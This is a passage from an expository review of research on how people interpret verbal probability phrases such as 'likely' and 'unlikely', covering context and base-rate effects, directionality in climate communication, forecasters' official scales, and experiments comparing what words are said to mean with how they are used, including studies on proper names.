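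Reagan and colleagues' three methods are also similar, since all of them ask people to match words with percentages. In the which-outcome task, people answer with an outcome instead, and even the usual ranking of the words no longer holds. By the usual translations, "certain" should go with the most probable value on a chart and "unlikely" with one of the rarer ones. In the battery experiments, however, most people called the shortest duration certain. Teigen and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people preferred to call four hours "unlikely", although no battery in the sample had lasted that long.

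## Does the sentence around the word change the answer?

Most of the large surveys show people a phrase on its own, but readers nearly always see these phrases in a sentence about an event. They usually have an idea of how common the event is, how bad it would be and why someone is mentioning it. Each can change the number they assign to the phrase, in one experiment by more than 20 points.

### With and without a statement

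The most direct comparison comes from *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), a study mainly intended to test ways of printing official percentages beside the words. Its 924 participants, about half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" go on deteriorating. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared in two statements. Participants gave the lowest, best and highest percentage they thought the writers meant. Afterwards, 809 people gave the same three figures for seven phrases on their own.

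The best estimates for "unlikely" averaged 29% in the statements and 22% for the phrase alone. For "likely", the averages were 73% and 75%. Both averages were closer to the middle of the scale in the statements, though only slightly for "likely".

Two other things changed along with the statement, however. People first said what the authors meant by a phrase and later what it meant "to you", and they may think that intelligence analysts use words differently than they do. Three of the four groups could also see or look up the official US ranges while they read the statements. Those ranges are 20–45% for "unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely", so anyone who adopted them would have moved "unlikely" up and "likely" down, as the averages did. The seven-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the statements themselves mattered.

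Changing what the sentence is about may matter more than removing the sentence. Wintle and colleagues compare their averages with earlier results from David Budescu and colleagues, who asked people about the same phrases in sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

| Where people saw the phrase | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Difference |
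|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 22% | 75% | 53 points |
| In intelligence statements | 29% | 73% | 44 points |
| In climate statements | 44% | 54% | 10 points |

The IPCC's official definitions don't easily explain why people interpreted the two phrases so similarly in the climate statements. The IPCC defines "likely" as above 66% and "unlikely" as below 33%, which is further apart than the American ranges, and two thirds of the participants had access to those definitions. But the IPCC's table gives only one end of each range, and other research has found that people give more moderate answers when the far end is missing. The participants were also different, and Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations varied with people's ideology and beliefs about climate change, so some of the answers probably reflect people's views on the climate as well as their reading of the word.

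### Common events and rare ones

The base rate of an event is how often events of that kind happen. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues tested its influence on professional weather forecasters, who are an unusually hard group to sway. The US National Weather Service allows them to use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain or snow, and "slight chance" only for 10% or 20%. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that when the forecasters were asked about medical statements, they put a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained at 39% on average, but a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot at 18%. The ankle figure is within their professional range for "chance", while the flu figure is within the range for "slight chance".

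In a second experiment, students read pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. "Probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains, for instance, meant a higher number in December than in October. According to *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, the students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. In the simplest version,

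reading = w × (number for the word) + (1 − w) × (base rate),

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a reader gives to the word. Suppose a reader takes "probable" to mean 70% and weights the two equally. If they think the chance of snow is normally 80% in December and 20% in October, they will read "probable" as 75% in December and 45% in October.

In the experiments, base rates strongly affected how people interpreted neutral phrases such as "possible" and high-probability phrases, but had much less effect on low-probability ones such as "rarely". A single weight for all phrases doesn't fit this result, because the difference between the two months would then be (1 − w) × 60 points whatever the word means. Readers seem to rely more on the word when it expresses a low probability.

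A forecaster who calls October snow "probable" presumably knows that it is October, so a reader who averages in the base rate counts it twice. But this adjustment is sensible if the reader distrusts the forecaster, or if forecasters choose words by comparison with what is normal. Researchers can't tell these cases apart if their survey collects only the final number.

Averaging would also explain why people disagreed more about most phrases in a specific context than without one, as Brun and Teigen (1988) found with college students and Beyth-Marom (1982) found with political forecasters. The result is surprising because a sentence gives everyone the same event to think about, while Briggs objects that respondents to bare-phrase surveys each imagine a different example. Wallsten and Budescu think the reason is that people interpret the same context differently. Two readers who both take "likely"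 to mean 70% would agree without the sentence, but if one puts the event's base rate at 80% and the other at 20%, they will end up 30 points apart on the formula above.

Briggs may still be right that people think of their own examples. But the results suggest that those examples make answers vary less than a shared sentence does when people hold different views about it. So the narrow ranges in surveys of bare phrases probably understate how much readers of a real report will disagree.

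### Serious outcomes

Weber and Hilton (1990) found that people read probability phrases in medical scenarios as higher probabilities when the consequences were more severe. Severity is hard to separate from base rates in medicine because serious illnesses are generally rarer than mild ones, but base rates alone would have led people to give the serious illnesses lower numbers.

Other evidence on severity is mixed. Cancer patients in a study by Sutherland and colleagues (1991) responded similarly whether the described side effect of a blood transfusion was illness or death. The weather forecasters gave the "chance" of life-threatening effects a much lower number than the "chance" of a sprain, so any effect of severity there was weaker than the effect of rarity. Wintle and colleagues count Harris and Corner's later work on environmental risks among the evidence that severity matters. Severity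 probably has an effect, but measuring it requires holding the base rate constant, which ordinary medical examples don't do.

Bad outcomes don't always raise the number people assign to a phrase. Mullet and Rivet (1991) asked people about 24 French expressions in predictions about schoolchildren. On average, people gave the same phrase a higher estimate when it described a child's chances of passing a test than when it described the chances of failing. People may expect children to pass, which would make this another effect of base rates.

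### What the speaker is trying to do

A doctor who thinks a serious illness is probable may soften the news by telling the patient that it is "possible". A patient who suspects this will take the word to mean a higher probability than usual. This could produce Weber and Hilton's result even if severity had no direct effect on how people judge probability, because speakers have more reason to soften bad news than good news.

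Speakers also choose words to correct one another. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, cite an experiment in which people described a 30% probability. They more often called it "unlikely" after someone else had estimated 50%, and more often called it "a chance" after someone else had estimated 10%. Their wording indicated whether the previous estimate was too high or too low. Teigen (2022) calls such implications "surplus" meanings and notes that most researchers have instead studied how accurately listeners recover the probability the speaker had in mind.

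Wallsten and Budescu review two studies that used very different methods and both found that people who received a verbal forecast generally gave it a number closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. One of the studies also found that people's membership functions were wider for phrases someone else had chosen than for phrases they had chosen themselves. A survey therefore needs to specify whether respondents should answer as the person using the phrase or the person reading it, which a question like "What does 'likely' mean to you?" does not do.

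### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

Two phrases can convey nearly the same probability but draw attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a small chance of flooding" makes people think about how a flood could happen, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think about why it won't. This property is called directionality, and researchers test for it by asking people to complete a sentence that ends in "because". A phrase is positive if people complete the sentence with reasons for the event, and negative if they give reasons against it.

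Juanchich and colleagues studied the consequences in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. They focused on the IPCC's official vocabulary, which uses negative phrases for low probabilities. In the first experiment, 301 UK residents each saw one of four phrases in several tasks. They estimated the probability it conveyed and chose a reason why an area would or wouldn't flood, such as being close to the river or far from it. They also judged whether a climate scientist who used the phrase in a round-table discussion agreed or disagreed with the others. Finally, they did a which-outcome task with a graph of projected sea-level rise.

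| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the event | Thought the scientist disagreed | Chose an amount outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| "There is a small probability" | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| "There is a small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The average probabilities did not differ significantly, but all the other measures did. "The likelihood is low" contains no "un-" or "not", yet most people gave reasons against the event, so grammar alone doesn't determine directionality. Directionality is also a matter of degree, since people were almost evenly divided over "a small probability".

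The second experiment, with 481 people, compared only "unlikely" and "a small possibility". This time people took "unlikely" to mean a slightly but significantly higher probability (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%). But 97% of the people who saw "unlikely" chose a reason against the event, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that "unlikely" was the stronger forecast of a flood.

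Misreading the graph doesn't explain why people chose sea levels that no climate model had projected. In the second experiment, the 86% of participants who answered all three questions about the graph correctly chose such levels as often as the other participants did. The imagined round-table debate is a more serious concern because it invites people to look for disagreement. Juanchich and colleagues therefore put the phrases into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, the average was 1.17 standard deviations higher with "a small possibility" than with "unlikely", a very large difference. For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the difference was only 0.21 standard deviations. The effect is real in both cases, but its size depends heavily on the event.

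A later experiment attributed the forecasts to the IPCC itself and showed each of 802 people one of four versions. The numerical version gave a 10–33% probability that warming would reach 3 °C. Like "a small probability", it drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen, and people inferred more agreement among scientists than they did from "unlikely". The fourth version said it was "likely" that temperatures would *not* reach 3 °C, and its results resembled those for "unlikely". So directionality depends on the whole statement as well as on the phrase. People were equally concerned about the forecast whichever version they read, which suggests that wording can change how solid a forecast seems without changing how much it worries people.

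Phrasing can also change decisions. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, compared the IPCC's negative phrases with positive phrases that conveyed similar probabilities. The positive phrases led to more cautious decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an older experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of working as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability.

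Directionality also affects how people combine forecasts. When two advisers both call an event "rather likely", some listeners conclude that it is "quite likely", and two forecasts of "rather unlikely" can become "quite unlikely". Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, found that the direction of the phrases, not whether the probability is high or low, determines which way the conclusion moves, so a table of percentages for individual phrases would not predict this effect.

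### Why negative phrases get more scattered answers

People also agree less about what negative phrases mean. The best estimates for Wintle and colleagues' statements had a standard deviation of about 21 points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for both "likely" and "very likely". Smithson and colleagues (2012) had found this too. They also found that answers for negative phrases were closer to 50%, but Wintle and colleagues did not find that.

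Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive phrase makes people focus on the outcome, which may make it easier to give a number. They also suggest that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, and so get less practice in judging unlikely ones. Another possibility is that some readers miss the "un-", as Kucharski suspected in CAPphrase. Suppose nine people in ten answer around 22% for "unlikely", with the same 13-point spread as for "likely", while one in ten misreads it and answers around 75%. The average would be about 27% and the standard deviation about 21 points, close to the 29% and 21 points that Wintle and colleagues observed. This doesn't prove that anyone misread the word, but a few such errors are enough to make a word look much vaguer than it is.

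All of these negative phrases express low probabilities, so the scatter could come from the low probability instead of the negative wording. The climate experiments offer a better comparison because all four of their phrases express low probabilities. The standard deviations were 13 points for "unlikely" and 11 for "the likelihood is low", compared with 8 for "a small probability" and 9 for "a small possibility". Negative wording seems to matter, although the gap is smaller than in the intelligence statements. The positive phrases also had slightly lower averages, and answers closer to zero have less room to vary.

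### Does a word have a number of its own?

Supporters of bare-phrase surveys can argue that a phrase has a core meaning, which the sentence around it adjusts, and that asking about the phrase alone is the way to measure that meaning. Mosteller and Youtz found similar averages across studies and described context effects as mild, both of which support this view. *Statistical Science* published their article with comments for and against their proposal to codify the phrases, including one by Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language (listed in Stanford University's *Herbert H. Clark*).

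Wallsten and Budescu reach nearly the opposite conclusion from much of the same literature. They call context effects "pervasive" and take the weather forecasters' answers as a sign that nobody can set the meanings of the words by rule. If even people who use an official definition every day abandon it when the subject changes from rain to medicine, other people are unlikely to follow a definition printed in a table.

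The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Mosteller and Youtz compared the averages of whole studies. If two surveys each asked about "chance" once for a sprained ankle and once for a flu shot, both would report the same average of about 28%, even though answers for the two sentences differed by 21 points. We would expect stable averages across studies if each study mixed common events with rare ones, so we can learn little from them about any particular sentence.

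Phrases may still have a core meaning even if context changes how people interpret them. The averaging account of base rates requires one, since the reader needs some number or range for the word before combining it with the base rate. Wallsten and Budescu also cite studies in which context changed how people interpreted *numerical* probabilities. Most people would still say that "70%" has a meaning of its own and that readers bring in their own beliefs about the event. The same could be true of "likely".

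If answers about a word on its own measure a core meaning, someone who gives a higher number than others for "likely" alone should also tend to give a higher number when the word appears in a statement. If there is no core meaning, the two answers should be unrelated. Group averages can't show which is true, but Wintle and colleagues collected both kinds of answer, so their data could be used to check.

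Even if the test succeeded, the core would be a range of probabilities rather than a single percentage. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could stand for, the typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 for "possible". The core would also have to include directionality, which numbers can't express.

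Kipper and Jameson (1994), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Vague Probability Expressions*, built a computer dialogue system on roughly this view. They measured membership functions for 29 German expressions and stored them in the system. The system also took account of what the listener already expected, what the speaker wanted to achieve and which other expressions the speaker could have used. A survey of bare phrases supplies only the stored curves, or more often one point on each. If researchers ask a language model what "a chance" means in a sentence about a flu shot, they need to compare its answer with people's answers to that same sentence, because the forecasters' 18% and 39% were both answers about the same word.

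## Do people use a word as they say they do when asked point-blank?

Most of the evidence so far, including the weather forecasters' figures for "a chance", comes from asking people what they mean by a word. They may not use the word the way they describe it.

Someone might write "probably" whenever they are slightly more than half sure, but answer 75% when a researcher asks what the word means. If enough people did this, a language model trained on their writing would learn to use the word as they do, but would appear to misunderstand it when compared with their survey answers.

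This is only a conjecture, but a plausible one. People choose words quickly and mostly without thinking, whereas hardly anyone has to name a percentage for "probably" outside a survey. The contrast isn't absolute, because models also learn from dictionaries, official scales and articles about surveys like these.

Even when people describe their own habits correctly, the number they report for a word can differ from the average probability at which they use it. Someone might write "probably" whenever they are 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% sure of something, and give the midpoint, 75%, when asked what the word means. If in a typical month they are 60% sure four times, 70% sure three times, 80% sure twice and 90% sure once, their uses of "probably" average 70%. The five-point gap arises because they use the word more often at the lower probabilities.

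To test the conjecture, researchers need to know how probable the writer thought the event was. Ordinary text rarely shows this, so the best evidence comes from settings where a rule, a later outcome or a picture gives a probability.

### Forecasters and their scales

The US National Weather Service has a fixed list of expressions for rain. Its forecasters use a separate list for hazardous weather, which appears in the *Graphical Hazardous Weather Outlook*. The two lists use very different words for the same number.

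| Probability | Rain forecast | Hazard outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | "Slight chance" | "Moderate likelihood" |
| 30% | "Chance" | "High likelihood" |
| 40–50% | "Chance" | "Very high likelihood" |
| 60–70% | "Likely" | "Very high likelihood" |
| 80% or more | No probability word | "Very high likelihood" |

The rain percentage is the chance of measurable rain at any given point in the forecast area. For a hazard, forecasters multiply their confidence that it will occur by the share of the area it would affect, which gives roughly the same kind of probability. A forecaster who is 60% confident of hail across 60% of the area gets 36%, the threshold for "very high likelihood". If the forecaster is 90% confident but expects hail in only a tenth of the area, the result is 9%, a "low likelihood". The hazard scale's thresholds are presumably this low because severe weather seldom has even a one-in-three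 chance of striking a particular place.

In these two products, something can have a "very high likelihood" at a much lower probability than it needs to be called "likely". The rain forecasts also never use "likely" for an 80% chance, because forecasters drop the probability word at that point. The median answer for "likely" in Kucharski's online quiz was 75%, which is higher than the rain scale allows for that word. Most of the quiz volunteers were probably not thinking of rain, so the comparison shows only that a word's use in one large body of text can differ from its reported meaning.

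Other official bodies define "likely" differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% at the IPCC. US intelligence uses 55–80%. All of these bodies and the rain forecasters would call a probability "likely" only if it fell between 66% and 70%.

A scale shows when writers are supposed to use a word, but they may not follow it. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who contribute to the climate panel's reports. Thirteen of the 16 physical scientists said they followed the official guidance on expressing confidence "always" or "very frequently", compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. The probability ranges that the experts gave for "likely" and "very unlikely"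 agreed only partly with the official ones, and were wider when the words appeared in a sentence from an IPCC report.

This looks like a gap between reported meaning and use, but Kause and colleagues didn't record what probabilities the experts had in mind when they wrote their chapters. Some experts may consult the table when they write but answer surveys from intuition, as the conjecture would predict, while others may ignore the table in both cases.

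### What weather offices tell the public

In *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?*, Lenhardt and colleagues (2020) studied how forecasters write to the public by coding 8,900 tweets from the National Weather Service's local offices. They found many probability phrases but few numbers. Most of the phrases were unqualified, such as "a chance" of storms with no indication of whether it was small or large.

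Two public surveys then tested how people interpret the most common phrases. People agreed more on qualified phrases than on unqualified ones, though their answers varied widely for both. The poster for *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?* also reports that answers varied less for low-probability qualifiers, such as "very low" and "small", than for "good" and "significant".

So the offices mostly use the kind of phrase whose meaning the public agrees on least. Translation surveys include one question per phrase, however often people write it, and their lists contain many qualified phrases such as "highly likely" and "almost certain". Average agreement across such a list will overstate how well readers agree about the forecasts they see.

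The tweets are less useful for testing the conjecture because forecasters rarely included a number. The tweets show which words forecasters prefer, but not the probabilities at which they use them.

### Checking words against outcomes

Radiologists write phrases such as "likely pneumonia" in thousands of reports, and doctors often find out later whether the patient had pneumonia. In principle, researchers can therefore compare the probability radiologists assign to a phrase in a survey with how often the finding turned out to be present when they used it.

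In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed a method for comparing how radiologists say they understand phrases such as "likely" with how they use them. They turn survey answers about each phrase into a probability distribution instead of a single figure. "Maybe", for instance, could become a curve that peaks at 50%. They then test whether the phrases are calibrated, meaning that findings described with a given level of confidence are present that often. If they aren't, the method recommends changes in wording, such as replacing 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

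The comparison doesn't separate how radiologists use a word from how well they judge probabilities. Suppose they say in a survey that "likely" means 70%, but only 55 of every 100 patients they describe as having "likely pneumonia" have it. They may write "likely" when they are 55% sure, which would make their survey answers wrong. Or they may write it when they are 70% sure and be overconfident about pneumonia. Wang and colleagues treat the survey answers as the meaning and count the whole difference as miscalibration. That is reasonable if the aim is to help doctors who read the word in the surveyed sense, but it assumes that radiologists use the word as they say they do, which is the question here.

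The survey answers may be unreliable too. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) notes that experts rate isolated phrases inconsistently. The rest of the sentence can also matter. In the paper's example, "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history".

### Describing a vase of marbles

Researchers can avoid the problem of overconfidence by showing people the probability. In *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022) showed 255 online participants pictures of vases, each containing 100 red and black marbles in varying proportions. Participants filled the gap between "If you randomly take a marble from this vase" and "that it is red" with any words except numbers and percentages.

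Participants produced 1,379 different responses, of which 24 occurred at least 50 times. In a translation task, by contrast, the researcher chooses the phrases. Van Tiel and colleagues prefer their method because asking about a word makes people reason about language. They consider it unclear whether translation answers measure meaning, use, or people's beliefs about either.

Their analysis also suggests a way in which meaning and use could come apart. Each phrase was most common over a limited range of probabilities and became gradually rarer on either side. This seems to support the idea that a word's meaning is itself a curve with a peak. Many linguists think instead that these words have sharp thresholds, so that "possible" is true of anything above 0%. To see how thresholds could produce peaks, suppose a speaker has only three phrases:

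- "possible", true above 0%
- "likely", true above 50%
- "almost certain", true above 90%

For a vase with 95 red marbles, "possible", "likely" and "almost certain" are all true. A listener who knows only that the phrase is true has one chance in 100 of guessing the exact number of red marbles after hearing "possible", one in 50 after "likely" and one in 10 after "almost certain". If the speaker chooses phrases in proportion to these chances, they will say "almost certain" 77% of the time, "likely" 15% and "possible" 8%. With 70 red marbles, they will say "likely" two thirds of the time and "possible" the other third. With 30, they will always say "possible", because it is the only true phrase.

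"Likely" is therefore most common for chances between 50% and 90%, although its meaning has no upper limit. This speaker could truthfully tell a researcher that "possible" covers a 95% chance and still hardly ever use the word to describe one.

Van Tiel and colleagues fitted full versions of the threshold and curve accounts to their data. The two did about equally well when the modelled speaker tried to be informative, but the threshold account did much worse when the speaker tried only to be truthful. So even good data on how people use a word may not reveal what it means, because different meanings can lead to the same choices.

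The displays don't perfectly record what people believed, because participants had to judge the proportions by eye. In a separate experiment, 50 people estimated the share of red marbles so that the model could allow for these errors. The main experiment recorded which phrases people wrote for each vase, so finding out what percentages people say those phrases mean would require a different task.

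### Listeners learn how a speaker talks

Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, studied what listeners expect speakers to say. In their first experiment, 420 participants saw a child asking for a blue or orange gumball from a machine that the child couldn't see into. An adult who could see inside was about to answer. Participants divided 100 points among two answers, such as "You might get a blue one" and "You'll probably get a blue one", and a third option for anything else.

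Participants disagreed about how high the chance must be before "probably" is a better choice than "might". One put the threshold at 50%, and another at 75%. Their ratings also depended on the other answer offered. They rated "might" highly over a wider range of chances when the other answer was "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one".

The next experiment tested whether these expectations change with experience. Eighty new participants watched 20 short videos of a speaker answering the child. One group saw a cautious speaker, who said "might" when 60% of the gumballs were the right colour and used "probably" only at 90%. The other group saw a confident speaker, who said "probably" at 60% and "might" at 25%. Participants then rated what the same speaker would say next. At 60%, the first group expected "might" and the second expected "probably".

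The cautious speaker had said "might" more often, so listeners may simply have learned that this speaker liked the word. Schuster and Degen therefore repeated the experiment with another 80 people and had both speakers say each word ten times. The difference was smaller but still clear. In a third experiment, hearing a speaker also changed the probabilities listeners inferred from the words. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports that listeners who heard more than one speaker formed separate expectations for each.

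If 20 sentences can change what "probably" conveys, the word is unlikely to have one fixed numerical meaning in use. A survey respondent has no particular speaker to adapt to and must imagine a typical one, while people familiar with a forecaster or doctor may have learned how that person uses the word. Models learn from text by both cautious and confident writers, so it is also less clear that there is a single ordinary use for them to learn.

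### Naess, Mates and Cavell

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued about whether to ask people what a word means or observe how they use it. In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess objected that other philosophers made claims about what ordinary people mean by "true" without asking them. He gave questionnaires to people with no philosophical training and found that their definitions varied about as much as the philosophers' did. Later questionnaires asked whether one sentence could replace another without changing what was asserted. In 1953 Naess published a study of the expressions "true", "perfectly certain" and "extremely probable".

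In *On the Verification of Statements about Ordinary Language* (1958), the American philosopher Benson Mates discussed a disagreement between two leading Oxford philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and J. L. Austin, over the word "voluntary". Ryle thought that people ordinarily apply it only to actions that someone shouldn't have done, while Austin pointed out that people also make gifts voluntarily. Mates argued that if two such careful speakers could disagree, neither could settle the matter by consulting his own sense of the language.

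Mates described two ways to find out what a person means by a word. The extensional method is to collect many cases in which the person applies the word and work out what they have in common. The intensional method is to ask the person what they mean, confront them with awkward cases, and let them revise the answer until they are satisfied. The vase experiment is close to the first method. A translation task resembles the second, but without the awkward cases. Nobody asks a respondent who typed 70 for "likely" whether they would withhold the word at 60%, or shows them a forecast in which they used it at 55%.

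Stanley Cavell argued in *Must We Mean What We Say?* (1958) that native speakers don't normally need evidence about what people say in their language, because they are the source of that evidence. They can make mistakes, but a fluent speaker who reports what "we say" isn't predicting the result of a survey.

Cavell's point is convincing for many facts about probability phrases. English speakers know without a questionnaire that "almost certain" is stronger than "possible", and that "it is likely, but it won't happen" sounds wrong. The point is much less convincing for percentages. People can use "likely" well without ever connecting it to a number, so fluency gives them no special authority about which number fits. Kent's colleagues were all competent speakers, yet they disagreed widely about "serious possibility".

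### Who is "Gödel"?

The same disagreement later led researchers to run a series of experiments on proper names, which compared reported meaning with use much more directly. The experiments concern reference, the relation between a name and the person or thing it stands for. According to the classical description theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Many people know only that Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, so when they say "Gödel", the name would refer to whoever proved it.

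The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had found the proof credited to Gödel, and that Gödel had stolen it. The description theory implies that, in this case, people who say "Gödel" have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thought this was plainly false. He favoured the causal-historical theory, which holds that a name refers to whoever first received it, through a chain of speakers who passed it on.

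In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave such stories to students at Rutgers University in the United States and to students in Hong Kong, and asked whom a character was "talking about" when he used the name "Gödel". About 58% of the Western students agreed with Kripke, while the Hong Kong students leaned towards the description theory. Ziółkowski recounts in *The Reference of Proper Names, Semantic Intuitions and Experimental Philosophy* that Machery and colleagues used this difference to question whether philosophers should rely on intuitions about names at all.

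Other researchers have repeated the result several times, but the figures depend on the wording. *The Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt and Porot, 2018) lists later versions in which between 39% and 74% of Western participants gave Kripke's answer. Many people may also have misunderstood the question. When Sytsma and Livengood asked 73 participants how they had interpreted it, 44 said they took it to ask whom the character *thought* he was talking about.

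Genoveva Martí and Michael Devitt raised a more basic objection: the researchers had asked people for opinions about reference when they should have observed them using names. Speaking a language gives a person plenty of experience with names but no special insight into how names work. In *Whither Experimental Semantics?* (2012), Devitt proposes testing theories mainly against usage, either by looking at existing texts or by getting people to produce the name themselves.

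Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly de Blanc answered in 2009 with a study in India, Mongolia and France. In their story, the astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih is known only for determining the times of the solstices, but he stole the discovery. Some participants judged whether the sentence "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer" was true, and others said whom a student was talking about when using the name. Both questions produced the same pattern in all three countries. About a third of participants called the sentence true, as the description theory predicts, and two thirds called it false.

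Martí doubted that this tested use, since participants still had to reflect on someone else's sentence. Devitt and Porot disagree, arguing that calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it oneself, even though the experimenter supplied the words.

### Asking for an opinion of the thief

Devitt and Porot then ran the test Martí had wanted. They recruited 256 people online and removed 41 who failed an attention check. Each participant read one story and answered one question. Some read about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, and others about Ambiorix, a leader of the Gauls who really existed but whose famous battles turn out to be legends.

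In the usage task, participants wrote free responses to questions including "what is your opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih?" Someone who uses the name for the real discoverer should express admiration, and someone who uses it for the thief should express disapproval, without either having to think about reference. The other groups judged a statement as true or false, or said directly whom the name referred to. The table gives the share of answers that contradict the description theory.

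| Task | Tsu Ch'ung Chih | Ambiorix |
|---|---|---|
| Writing freely | 95% | 100% |
| Judging a statement the description theory makes true | 95% | 67% |
| Judging a statement the description theory makes false | 81% | 96% |
| Saying whom the name refers to | 80% | 92% |

The 67% probably comes from the wording. That statement called Ambiorix "a legendary person who did not really exist", and "legendary" can also mean famous. When the researchers shortened it to "Ambiorix did not really exist", the figure was 81%.

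Devitt and Porot had expected people's opinions about reference to conflict with their usage, and they report with some surprise that the two agreed. In their pilot study, however, only 53% gave Kripke's answer when asked whom "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" referred to. After they reworded one sentence of the story and added a short introduction to the question, 80% gave that answer in the main study and 90% in a further repeat. The free answers about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, by contrast, were virtually the same in the pilot and the main study. Had they stopped after the pilot, they would have concluded that people misdescribe their own use of names.

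Each cell of the table covers only 14 to 31 people, so chance may explain some of the change. The researchers also had to interpret the free answers. They discarded eight of the 22 about Ambiorix because they fitted neither theory clearly, and independent coders sometimes disagreed about which answers to discard. But for the description theory to be right, nearly all the discarded answers would have to reflect a usage that almost none of the clear ones showed.

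One objection is that the story gave the name a new meaning. Readers learn that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief, so "the man who stole the discovery" might become the description they attach to his name. In a follow-up, participants wrote as if speaking to someone from Hong Kong, where, in the story, people know only the old description. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 89% still expressed disapproval of the thief. All these participants were Americans, so the results don't show whether usage differs between cultures as the 2004 answers did. Devitt and Porot predict that it doesn't.

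### Use depends on the situation too

*Testing the causal theory of reference* (Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola, 2017) shows that tests of use can be just as sensitive to small changes. The researchers gave 30 students in Genoa a set of stories. In one, a detective's employers want to find "the painter of *The Woman on the Beach*, Mr. Marco Salvi", but the detective discovers that the real painter is Eugenio Marini. The students then chose a picture to show whom they would look for.

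With the plain question, students chose the man called Marco Salvi 58% of the time and the real painter 27% of the time. When the question added that the employers wanted a similar painting, a second group chose the real painter 67% of the time and Marco Salvi only 17%. The students probably worked out whom the employers needed and ignored the mistaken name, since a few extra words are unlikely to have changed whom the name "Marco Salvi" refers to.

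Domaneschi and colleagues tested this explanation by asking 61 students a second question. In one story, Yalmo is known as the site of a battle that really took place on the nearby island of Grund. Participants first chose where they would go if someone asked them to visit "Yalmo, the place of the 99-days battle", and then chose the name they would use for the place they had visited. With place names, the most common response was to pick the island and call it Grund. These participants went where they thought the speaker wanted them to go, but they didn't think "Yalmo" was the island's name. With the names of people, the most common response was to pick the person who had the name and call them by it.

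How a listener acts on a word is an imperfect guide to what they think it means. A patient who suspects a doctor of softening bad news may prepare for a 70% chance after hearing "possible", yet give the word a much lower number in a survey. An observer who compared the two figures would find a large gap between reported meaning and behaviour, even though the patient understood the word the same way both times.

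Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, have since applied usage tests to words such as "tiger". No comparable tests exist for "likely" or "probably". The results for names don't automatically apply to these words, because a name either refers to the thief or it doesn't, while the way people use a probability phrase can differ from its reported meaning by any number of percentage points.

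### Asking and observing the same people

Researchers have rarely recorded the probabilities at which people write a phrase and then asked the same people what percentage it means. Devitt and Porot gave each participant only one task, so even the close agreement they found is between different groups of people. The vase and gumball experiments measure how people use phrases and expect them to be used, while translation surveys measure what other people, in other settings, say the phrases mean.

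A few studies come closer to comparing how people use a word with how they say they use it. The weather forecasters write under a known rule for "chance", but the researchers asked them about medicine, where the rule doesn't apply. The climate scientists answered questions about terms they use in their own writing, but nobody knows how closely that writing follows the official definitions.

Lundrigan and colleagues obtained both a report and a decision from each of their potential jurors, and the reports helped to predict the verdicts. But convicting someone is different from choosing a word, and a report can predict behaviour while being consistently too high or too low. For "probably", the direction and size of any such error are unknown. Finding them would take an experiment in which the same people both write the word and define it.

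## Does it matter which country and language the respondents come from?

Surveys in different countries often produce different percentages for what is meant to be the same phrase. Culture is only one possible reason. The survey has often been translated, so respondents read different words, and the samples may also contain different kinds of people, such as students in one country and the general public in the other. The largest differences seem to come from translation. When people from different countries assign percentages to the same English phrases, their averages are mostly within a few points of each other.

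### Climate statements in 17 languages

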